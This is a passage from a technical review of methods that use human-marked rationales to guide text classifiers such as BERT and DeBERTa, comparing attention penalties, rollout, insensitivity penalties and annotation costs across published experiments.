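| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 |

In the joint rows, the classifier minimises the sum of the task loss and the explanation loss, which is the usual method. Guiding attention raised attention's AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. DecompX stayed at about 58, and a version that includes the classification layer went from 58.5 to 58.4. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because it includes the top layer's attention weights. Average precision also rose for attention, from 39.8 to 76.7, but stayed at about 58 for DecompX. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly found that SHAP explanations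 did not follow changes in attention.

Joint training barely changed rollout or input × gradient explanations, even when it guided them. It left the explanation loss for rollout at 0.064, while training on that loss alone reduced it to 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen their settings for low task loss, and leaving the explanation loss high kept the task loss low.

They therefore tried constrained training, which sets a limit $b$ on the explanation loss:

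$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

The limit $b$ on the explanation loss was close to the lowest value reachable without the task loss. Applying this limit to rollout raised agreement with the marked evidence under every technique, including ALTI (59.0 to 87.9) and DecompX (57.5 to 81.3), but classification F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1. Applying the same limit to attention did not lower F1, but it also did not change agreement under DecompX.

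The results for constrained input × gradient are less reliable. Only about one run in three reached a low value for both losses, so the researchers trained extra classifiers until they had 15 successful ones, and averaged only those.

Most of the improvement was specific to short film-review sentences. The researchers also scored the classifiers on 50 Yelp reviews, using marks that a language model drafted and the researchers corrected. On the Yelp reviews, constrained rollout raised DecompX's score from 60.3 to 67.9, a gain of 7.6 points, compared with almost 24 points on SST. On full-length film reviews, the score for input × gradient rose only from 58.1 to 59.3.

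The same classifiers give opposite results under different techniques, which is strong evidence that agreement under a guided technique can be misleading. The drop in F1 is harder to interpret because the rule that produced the SST marks can miss negation, so some of the drop may come from training the classifier to follow poor marks. The experiments also cover only one pre-trained model and one task.

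Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, found a small improvement under explanation techniques that training didn't use. They trained RoBERTa on HateXplain with a second output that predicts which tokens people marked. AUPRC rose from 0.55 to 0.58 for integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP. But it also rose, to 0.56 and 0.49, when they used no marks and instead trained the network to discard information about demographic groups. At least part of the gain may therefore come from the extra training objective rather than from the marks.

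### How lower layers can still use unmarked words

When a network processes the review "A dull film, seen on a Friday", its first layer can copy information from "Friday" into the vector at "dull". If the top layer then puts all its attention on "dull", the explanation loss is zero, but the prediction still depends on both words.

Rollout would reveal the copying, at least in part. Each layer adds its input to its output, so rollout averages every attention pattern with a pattern in which each token attends only to itself. If the first layer's attention at "dull" is 0.4 on "dull" and 0.6 on "Friday", rollout credits that vector as follows:

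$$\text{dull}=0.5\times0.4+0.5=0.7,\qquad\text{Friday}=0.5\times0.6=0.3$$

When the top layer attends only to "dull", these shares carry over to the final scores (ignoring the classification token's attention to itself). Training then has to change the first layer to lower the score of "Friday".

The gradients show the same difference. Let $a_l$ be the rollout scores at layer $l$, which depend on the hidden vectors $h_l$ and $h_{l-1}$ and on the scores from the layer below, so that $a_l=\rho(h_l,h_{l-1};a_{l-1})$. Then

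$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h_l}\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h_{l-1}}\frac{\partial h_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

A penalty on top-layer attention has no equivalent of the last term. It still changes the lower layers through the hidden vectors, but only in ways that help the top layer attend to the right positions. It does not discourage the lower layers from moving information between words.

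Ferreira and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how well explanations agreed with the marked evidence. Joint guidance of attention improved agreement only in the top layer, while constrained guidance of rollout improved it throughout the network.

Rollout can also mislead, because it counts attention weights but ignores the size of the vectors they multiply. A small weight on a very large vector can still pass on a lot of information. This seems not to have happened much in these classifiers, since DecompX, which takes the vectors into account, also showed a large improvement.

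### What people think of the explanations

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, had people judge explanations directly rather than measuring how well the explanations matched marked evidence. They used the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. Both networks turned each sentence into a vector and classified the review from a weighted sum of these vectors. One learned the weights from human rationales and the other from the review labels alone.

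Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two copies of a review and its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences to which one of the networks gave the most weight. The workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, or said that the two were equal. At least two workers who had passed a control question had to agree. The comparison covered the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly:

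| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales vs. labels only | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Labels only vs. random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

The network trained only on labels often highlighted plot summary, while the one trained on rationales highlighted opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

The workers' judgments show that human marks can make explanations more convincing, but they were judgments of plausibility, and the highlighted sentences came from the guided weights. The design leaves less room for hidden reliance than BERT does, because each sentence gets its vector separately and information can't move between sentences before the weights apply. A sentence with a weight of zero therefore has no influence. Within a highlighted sentence, however, the network could still rely on a word like "spielberg".

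More convincing explanations can also make mistakes harder to notice. When both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. Strout and colleagues had too few such reviews for a firm conclusion, but the pattern resembles the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described in their example of a judge.

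### Three tests for real reliance

To show that a classifier relies on the marked words, researchers need more than good agreement under one technique. At a minimum, they should test three things on new texts:

1. **Agreement under non-guided techniques.** The explanations should match the marks better under techniques that training did not use.
2. **Stability under new kinds of change.** The prediction should stay the same when unmarked words change in ways that training did not include.
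3. **Loss of confidence without the marked words.** The probability of the predicted label should fall when the marked words go.

Agreement with the marked evidence doesn't by itself show that a network can classify text, even under a non-guided technique. Ferreira and colleagues trained some networks only on the explanation loss for rollout, without the task loss that would have taught them to tell good reviews from bad ones. These networks had a DecompX AUC of 83.3, higher than that of any classifier in the table.

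Low agreement between a classifier's explanations and the evidence people marked doesn't prove that the classifier uses shortcuts. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) studied the language models Mistral and Llama 3 and found that attribution techniques often gave high scores to formatting tokens, which the models need for internal processing.

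The second and third tests complement each other, as four possible classifiers for the "Friday" review show. The numbers are falls in the probability of a negative label:

| How the classifier works | Fall without "Friday" | Fall without "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "dull" alone | 0 | 0.318 |
| Adds up the evidence from both words | 0.091 | 0.219 |
| Uses "Friday" only when "dull" is missing | 0 | 0.200 |
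| Gives every text a probability of 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The network that copies "Friday" into the vector at "dull" behaves like the second row, so it fails the stability test no matter how closely its attention matches the mark. The constant classifier passes the stability test but fails the removal test. The classifier in the third row falls back on "Friday", which is harder to detect because it passes both tests. The fallback can be detected only by removing both words, which lowers the probability further.

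The removal test must use the human rationale, not the words that the classifier's own explanations rank highest, because words that influence the classifier may still be shortcuts. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) improved sufficiency and comprehensiveness under five attribution techniques without any human marks. They trained the classifier to resist small changes to its input, masked words with low scores, and pushed attention towards integrated gradients. With integrated gradients as the explanation, comprehensiveness on SST (scaled so that 1 is best) rose from 0.26 to 0.43.

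Scores from deletion tests need to be compared with those of an ordinary classifier of the same type. Kamp and colleagues found that average sufficiency was positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, even on the same texts and marks. Whether a classifier met a fixed threshold would therefore depend partly on the choice of model.

### What an insensitivity penalty targets

An insensitivity penalty directly targets only the stability test. It doesn't use an attribution technique, so every such technique is non-guided and none gives a circular result. The same is true of the method in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, which trains on predictions from the marked words. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that explanations will agree with the marked evidence, as the SHAP scores for "dull" and "Friday" and the *VisFIS*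 experiment showed. It also doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall when the marked words are removed.

Even the classifier's stability may hold only for the kinds of changes made in training. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to the negative logit whenever a review contains "Friday" or "popcorn", and many negative reviews contain both. In those reviews, changing one of the words has no effect because the other still triggers the shortcut. If the training program changes each unmarked word with a probability of 5%, it changes both in only one copy in 400. The average penalty is then a twentieth of what it would be if the shortcut depended on "Friday" alone. Changing half of the unmarked words would change both words in a quarter of the copies.

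Some shortcuts don't depend on particular words. If negative reviews in the training data tend to be shorter, a classifier can treat shortness as a sign of a bad film. Replacing words one for one keeps the length the same, so the penalty doesn't discourage relying on length. Deleting unmarked words or inserting irrelevant sentences during testing would expose the shortcut.

A large network may also memorise its training reviews. It could then recognise an altered review from the remaining words and repeat its original prediction, while still relying on unmarked words in new reviews. Researchers should therefore measure stability on new reviews that have their own human marks, using kinds of alteration not used in training.

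## Effects on accuracy

Shortcuts reduce errors on data like the training set, so a penalty that discourages them should slightly lower accuracy there and raise it on data where the shortcuts no longer hold. The experiments match this prediction only loosely. Many penalties barely change accuracy on data like the training set, and some of the gains on new data appear even when the words to ignore are chosen at random instead of by people.

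### Familiar data

Joshi and colleagues ran the broadest of the earlier comparisons. They trained BigBird-Base on film-review sentences from SST and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, penalising the gap between human marks and word scores. They used 18 penalties, combining three kinds of word score (input × gradient, final-layer attention, and scores from an extra component that learns to predict the marks) with six ways of measuring the gap.

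On SST, accuracy was 94.2% without a penalty and between 93.8% and 94.9% with one. On e-SNLI, F1 averaged over the classes was 76.2 without a penalty. It rose to about 79 with five of the six input × gradient penalties, but fell to between 69 and 75 with the learned scores.

A pre-trained network has already learned a lot about sentiment, which probably explains why it gains less than Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier did. Forcing a model to match the marks closely can also hurt performance, as when Ferreira and colleagues' constrained training on attention rollout lowered F1 by 3.3 points.

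### Accuracy against plausibility

How much accuracy a developer gives up depends on the weight of the penalty. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* maps the options by training about 30 classifiers for each combination of model and dataset. Each one minimises

$$w_1L_{\text{task}}+w_2L_{\text{marks}},\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

where the second loss favours the human rationale over random words from the same text. With $w_1=1$, this is ordinary training.

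Each point on a graph of the results shows one classifier's accuracy and how well its explanations agree with the marks. Suppose classifier A has an accuracy of 85% and an agreement of 70, B has 84% and 73, and C has 83% and 72. B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Choosing B over A lowers accuracy by one point and raises agreement by three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for.

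The table shows the differences, in points, between some of the classifiers the researchers selected and ordinary ones. Agreement is the AUPRC of LIME explanations.

| Texts | Model | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Linear model on word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Large | −0.73 | +2.51 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
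| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| Tweets | BERT-Large | −0.15 | +0.94 |

DistilBERT improved on both measures for tweets. This is possible because the optimiser trades off the two losses on the training data, while the graphs show results on test data.

These figures are probably slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the classifiers by eye from graphs of test results. In most experiments, they trained only the final classification layer, so the network beneath it could not learn to process the words differently. Training the whole network might produce larger gains and larger losses in accuracy.

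The selected DistilBERT classifier lost some accuracy on the original data but was 0.47 points more accurate than the ordinary one on a second hate-speech dataset. Another classifier on the same graph gained 1.32 points on the second dataset but lost 3.64 points on the original data.

### New datasets

Joshi and colleagues found much larger gains on datasets that the classifier had not seen in training. The table shows accuracy for sentiment and average F1 for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text. These are four of the 18 penalties, including two of the weakest on sentiment:

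| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Learned scores, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

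All five classifiers have similar accuracy on SST, so a developer who tested only on familiar data could not tell the good penalties from the bad ones. The best penalty also depends on the task, since the order loss did poorly on sentiment but had the best results on MNLI.

The gain of about six points on long film reviews is uncertain because each figure is an average over only three training runs, and accuracy without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. One bad run could account for much of the gain. With the absolute-error penalties, the standard deviation was only 1.3 to 2.0 points, so these penalties may mainly have prevented bad runs.

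Joshi and colleagues also tested pairs of film reviews in which people had edited one review to change its meaning. A classifier scores on a pair only if it labels both versions correctly. The absolute-error penalties raised this score from 73.9% to about 81%. On edited sentence pairs, the score rose by only about one percentage point, from 16.8%.

Joshi and colleagues replaced people's marks on each text with a sentiment dictionary of about 170,000 words and phrases, and the gains on new datasets were about as large. But most of the classifiers trained with the dictionary failed more often than the one trained without a penalty on artificial sentences that test single skills, such as handling negation.

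Accuracy varied erratically with the number of marked texts. On long film reviews, it was 92.4% with marks on a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. More marks should not lower accuracy, so this pattern suggests that chance differences between runs were as large as many of the reported effects.

*VisFIS*, which studies visual question answering, provides the most direct evidence on how an insensitivity penalty affects accuracy. Its KL penalty, used alone, slightly lowered accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

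The full method did better. It combines the task loss with four other goals: answering correctly from the marked objects alone, being unsure when only unmarked objects are present, giving unmarked objects low importance scores, and giving explanations that match the marks. The third goal replaced the KL penalty, which penalises changes in the prediction, because it worked better in tuning. On one dataset, the full method's accuracy on shifted data was up to 4.7 points higher than that of systems trained without marks and the best earlier method. Random marks didn't produce this improvement.

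*VisFIS* also examined whether stability and similar measures predict accuracy on shifted data. These measures did not improve predictions already based on a system's accuracy on familiar data. A classifier that passes a stability test therefore still needs an accuracy test on new data.

### Few training examples

Human marks should help most when labels are scarce, because there is less data to show which words matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with a control that earlier work on attention had lacked. For each text, they randomly chose as many words as people had marked, using unmarked words where possible. They then trained models to attend to either the marked words or the random ones.

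The experiments used BERT and DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT, on film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), hate speech, and comments for or against a topic. The training sets ranged from 100 examples to the full data. The experiments tested five loss functions, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

The next table shows BERT's F1 scores on film reviews, averaged over the two classes and the five losses. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and always choosing the same class scores about 0.33. The scores in the last three columns are also averaged over four other sentiment datasets.

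| Training reviews | Familiar: no penalty | Familiar: random words | Familiar: human marks | New: no penalty | New: random words | New: human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1,472 (all) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With 500 reviews, the penalty raised F1 on new data by about 0.2, but randomly chosen words worked as well as human marks. With all the reviews, neither affected F1 on new data. The human marks had a consistent advantage on familiar data, but it was only about 0.02 except with 100 reviews.

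The same thing happened on SST with 200 sentences. BERT scored 0.37 without a penalty, so it had learned almost nothing. Four of the five losses raised the score to between 0.84 and 0.89, whether the marks came from people or were random.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the penalty acts as noise that makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the network could reduce its training loss only by memorising. Without a penalty, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With a penalty, neither did, and the loss curves for human and random marks looked similar. A different penalty, which spreads attention evenly over all words, gave about the same accuracy as no penalty.

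The SHAP scores support this account. For BERT trained on all the film reviews, the AUC between SHAP scores and the human marks was 0.61 without a penalty and between 0.58 and 0.62 with a penalty based on those marks. If the marks had improved accuracy by making BERT rely on better evidence, SHAP should have shown some change, although it may miss small ones.

DeBERTa had less room to improve, since it scored 0.91 with only 100 film reviews and no penalty. When it trained on all the reviews, the penalty lowered its average F1 on the four new datasets from 0.78 to 0.65 with human marks and 0.64 with random words.

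Replacing words in the training texts may make better use of people's marks than supervising attention does. In the experiment where RoBERTa supplied the substitutes, using the marks to choose which words to replace gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found larger benefits from marks on small sets of images. They argue that adding a penalty to the task loss can fail because the two may pull the network's parameters in opposite directions. Their method alternates between two steps:

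1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Hide everything outside the marked region, and train one added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region.

Like an insensitivity penalty, the second step compares an input with a copy that keeps only the marked part. But it compares the network's internal features instead of its predictions, and it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

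Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks for each setting, on drawings and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in their beaks. In one task, the network had to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones. They then tested it on plain triangles and circles, to see whether it had learned the intended rule:

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
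|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced was rarely more accurate than training on labels alone. The two-step method did much better, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew, and disappeared when there were 1,000 images and nine in ten belonged to one class. In these drawings, however, one small region contains everything needed for the label, which is often not the case in text.

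### Planted shortcuts

Random words were no longer a good substitute for human marks when Herrewijnen and colleagues added a strong shortcut to a set of 500 film reviews. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews. In positive reviews, they replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks. In negative ones, they replaced full stops and exclamation marks with question marks.

They then tested the classifiers on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation flipped, so that it pointed to the wrong label. The table shows F1 with a squared-error penalty for BERT and an absolute-error penalty for DeBERTa:

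| Model and training | Unaltered reviews: 25% | Unaltered: 50% | Unaltered: 75% | Flipped punctuation: 25% | Flipped: 50% | Flipped: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human marks | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, no penalty | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
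| DeBERTa, random words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human marks | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

With 75% of the reviews altered, human marks raised BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. This is the study's clearest sign that it matters which words are marked. Averaged over all five losses, F1 was 0.77 with human marks and 0.60 with random words, but with the order loss the two scores were almost equal.

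BERT still used the punctuation. Its F1 of 0.01 on the flipped reviews means that it got nearly all of them wrong. It had learned to recognise opinions, but it followed the punctuation whenever the two disagreed. Testing only on unaltered reviews would not have revealed this.

The random words never included exclamation marks or question marks, so both kinds of penalty directed attention away from the shortcut. Only the human marks also directed it towards words that explain the label. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from directing the classifier to good evidence, which an insensitivity penalty doesn't do directly.

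Some of these results are uncertain. DeBERTa's scores on flipped reviews varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for human marks. For BERT on unaltered reviews, the published standard deviations are all zero, which is implausible for networks trained separately.

Penalties can suppress a planted shortcut more thoroughly when they target the exact words, as adversarial R4 did with the names that Ghitu and colleagues planted in film reviews. The shortcuts in both experiments were far stronger and simpler than most natural ones, so the results show what a penalty can do in favourable conditions.

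### More marks or more labels

Annotators who mark words could spend the same time labelling new texts. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on pathology reports, where the task was to identify which of 69 possible sites a cancer began in. The researchers started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 passages that specialists had highlighted or the same number of new labelled reports.

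They treated each passage as a short training text with its report's label. This is the same basic idea as training on marked phrases, and in preliminary tests it beat using the marks to guide attention. They tried a version of Longformer trained on medical text, and the same model with an extra attention mechanism for phrases:

| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | F1, basic model | Accuracy, extended model | F1, extended model |
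|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| With highlighted passages | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| With new reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

F1 here is an average over the sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones. The new reports helped more than the passages in every column, but they also supplied far more text, since an average report has about 600 words and an average passage about 14.

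Smaller numbers of passages had inconsistent effects. The basic model's F1 on kidney cancer was 0.521 with no added passages, and 0.522, 0.554 and 0.432 when Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 and 1,000 passages for each of ten common sites.

When the researchers in the same study deleted the highlighted passages from the training reports, accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.1% for the basic model and stayed at 90.0% for the extended one. Training on the passages alone gave 80.1% and 78.0%, respectively. The unmarked text evidently contained nearly all the useful information, and a strong insensitivity penalty based on these marks would train the classifier to ignore that text.

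Joshi and colleagues compared marking and labelling by the time each takes. Online workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a film-review sentence, 110 seconds to mark the evidence in a labelled one, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers estimated what different amounts of extra work would achieve, starting with 1,000 labelled sentences.

Researchers concluded that 30 minutes of marking was about as useful as 24 hours of labelling. That would make marking far more efficient than labelling, since 30 minutes is enough for only 16 sentences and 24 hours for 615. But on one set of film reviews, the two were equally useful only because neither helped. Accuracy was 88.0% with no extra work, 87.8% after 30 minutes of marking and 87.6% after 24 hours of labelling. After 48 hours, accuracy was 89.7% with labelling, 89.8% with labelling and marking, and 88.2% with marking alone.

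### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of human marks compares them with an equal number of random marks, using the same training. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' study, random marks also produced gains, so a comparison with ordinary training alone would have made those gains seem due to the human marks.

Several random seeds are necessary because training runs differ so much. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and each method gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

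$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs and each method is run three times, the standard error of the difference between their mean accuracies is 1.6 points, so a two-point gain could easily be chance. Eight runs of each method reduce the standard error to 1 point. With the 6.8-point standard deviation that Joshi and colleagues found on long film reviews, it would be 3.4 points even with eight runs.

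The weight of the penalty needs tuning for each type of penalty and dataset. On film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the squared-error penalty for an untrained BERT was about 0.0000008, because attention weights in a long text are tiny. With a weight of 1, this penalty would be almost a million times smaller than the task loss, which starts at about 0.69. Herrewijnen and colleagues rescaled each penalty to match the task loss before searching for a weight. Joshi and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout, although they also rescaled the word scores.

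Tuning can also fail. When Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT on 200 SST sentences with the KL penalty, their search selected a learning rate thousands of times smaller than usual, and F1 stayed below 0.5 with both kinds of marks. Every method, including ordinary training, needs an equally thorough search. Researchers should also report results for a range of penalty weights, because validation data similar to the training data may favour a weak penalty. With half of the reviews altered, larger weights improved both models' performance on flipped punctuation when they used human marks.

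Comparisons should also hold annotation time equal. By Joshi and colleagues' timings, labelling and marking 1,000 sentences takes as long as labelling about 1,870, so a classifier trained on 1,000 marked sentences should be compared with one trained on about 1,870 that are only labelled. If the 1,000 sentences already have labels, marking them takes as long as labelling about 785 new ones. The ratio will differ for long documents, because an annotator who has already read the text to label it can highlight a passage quickly.

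The results also need to be checked on larger models. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, BERT-base about 110 million and BERT-Large about 340 million, while current language models have billions. Consistency training has been tried on a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but it used hints in prompts, not human marks on individual words. DeBERTa scored high with only 100 reviews, which suggests that stronger models may gain less from marks on easy tasks. Tests of stronger models should therefore include harder tasks and data where known shortcuts fail.
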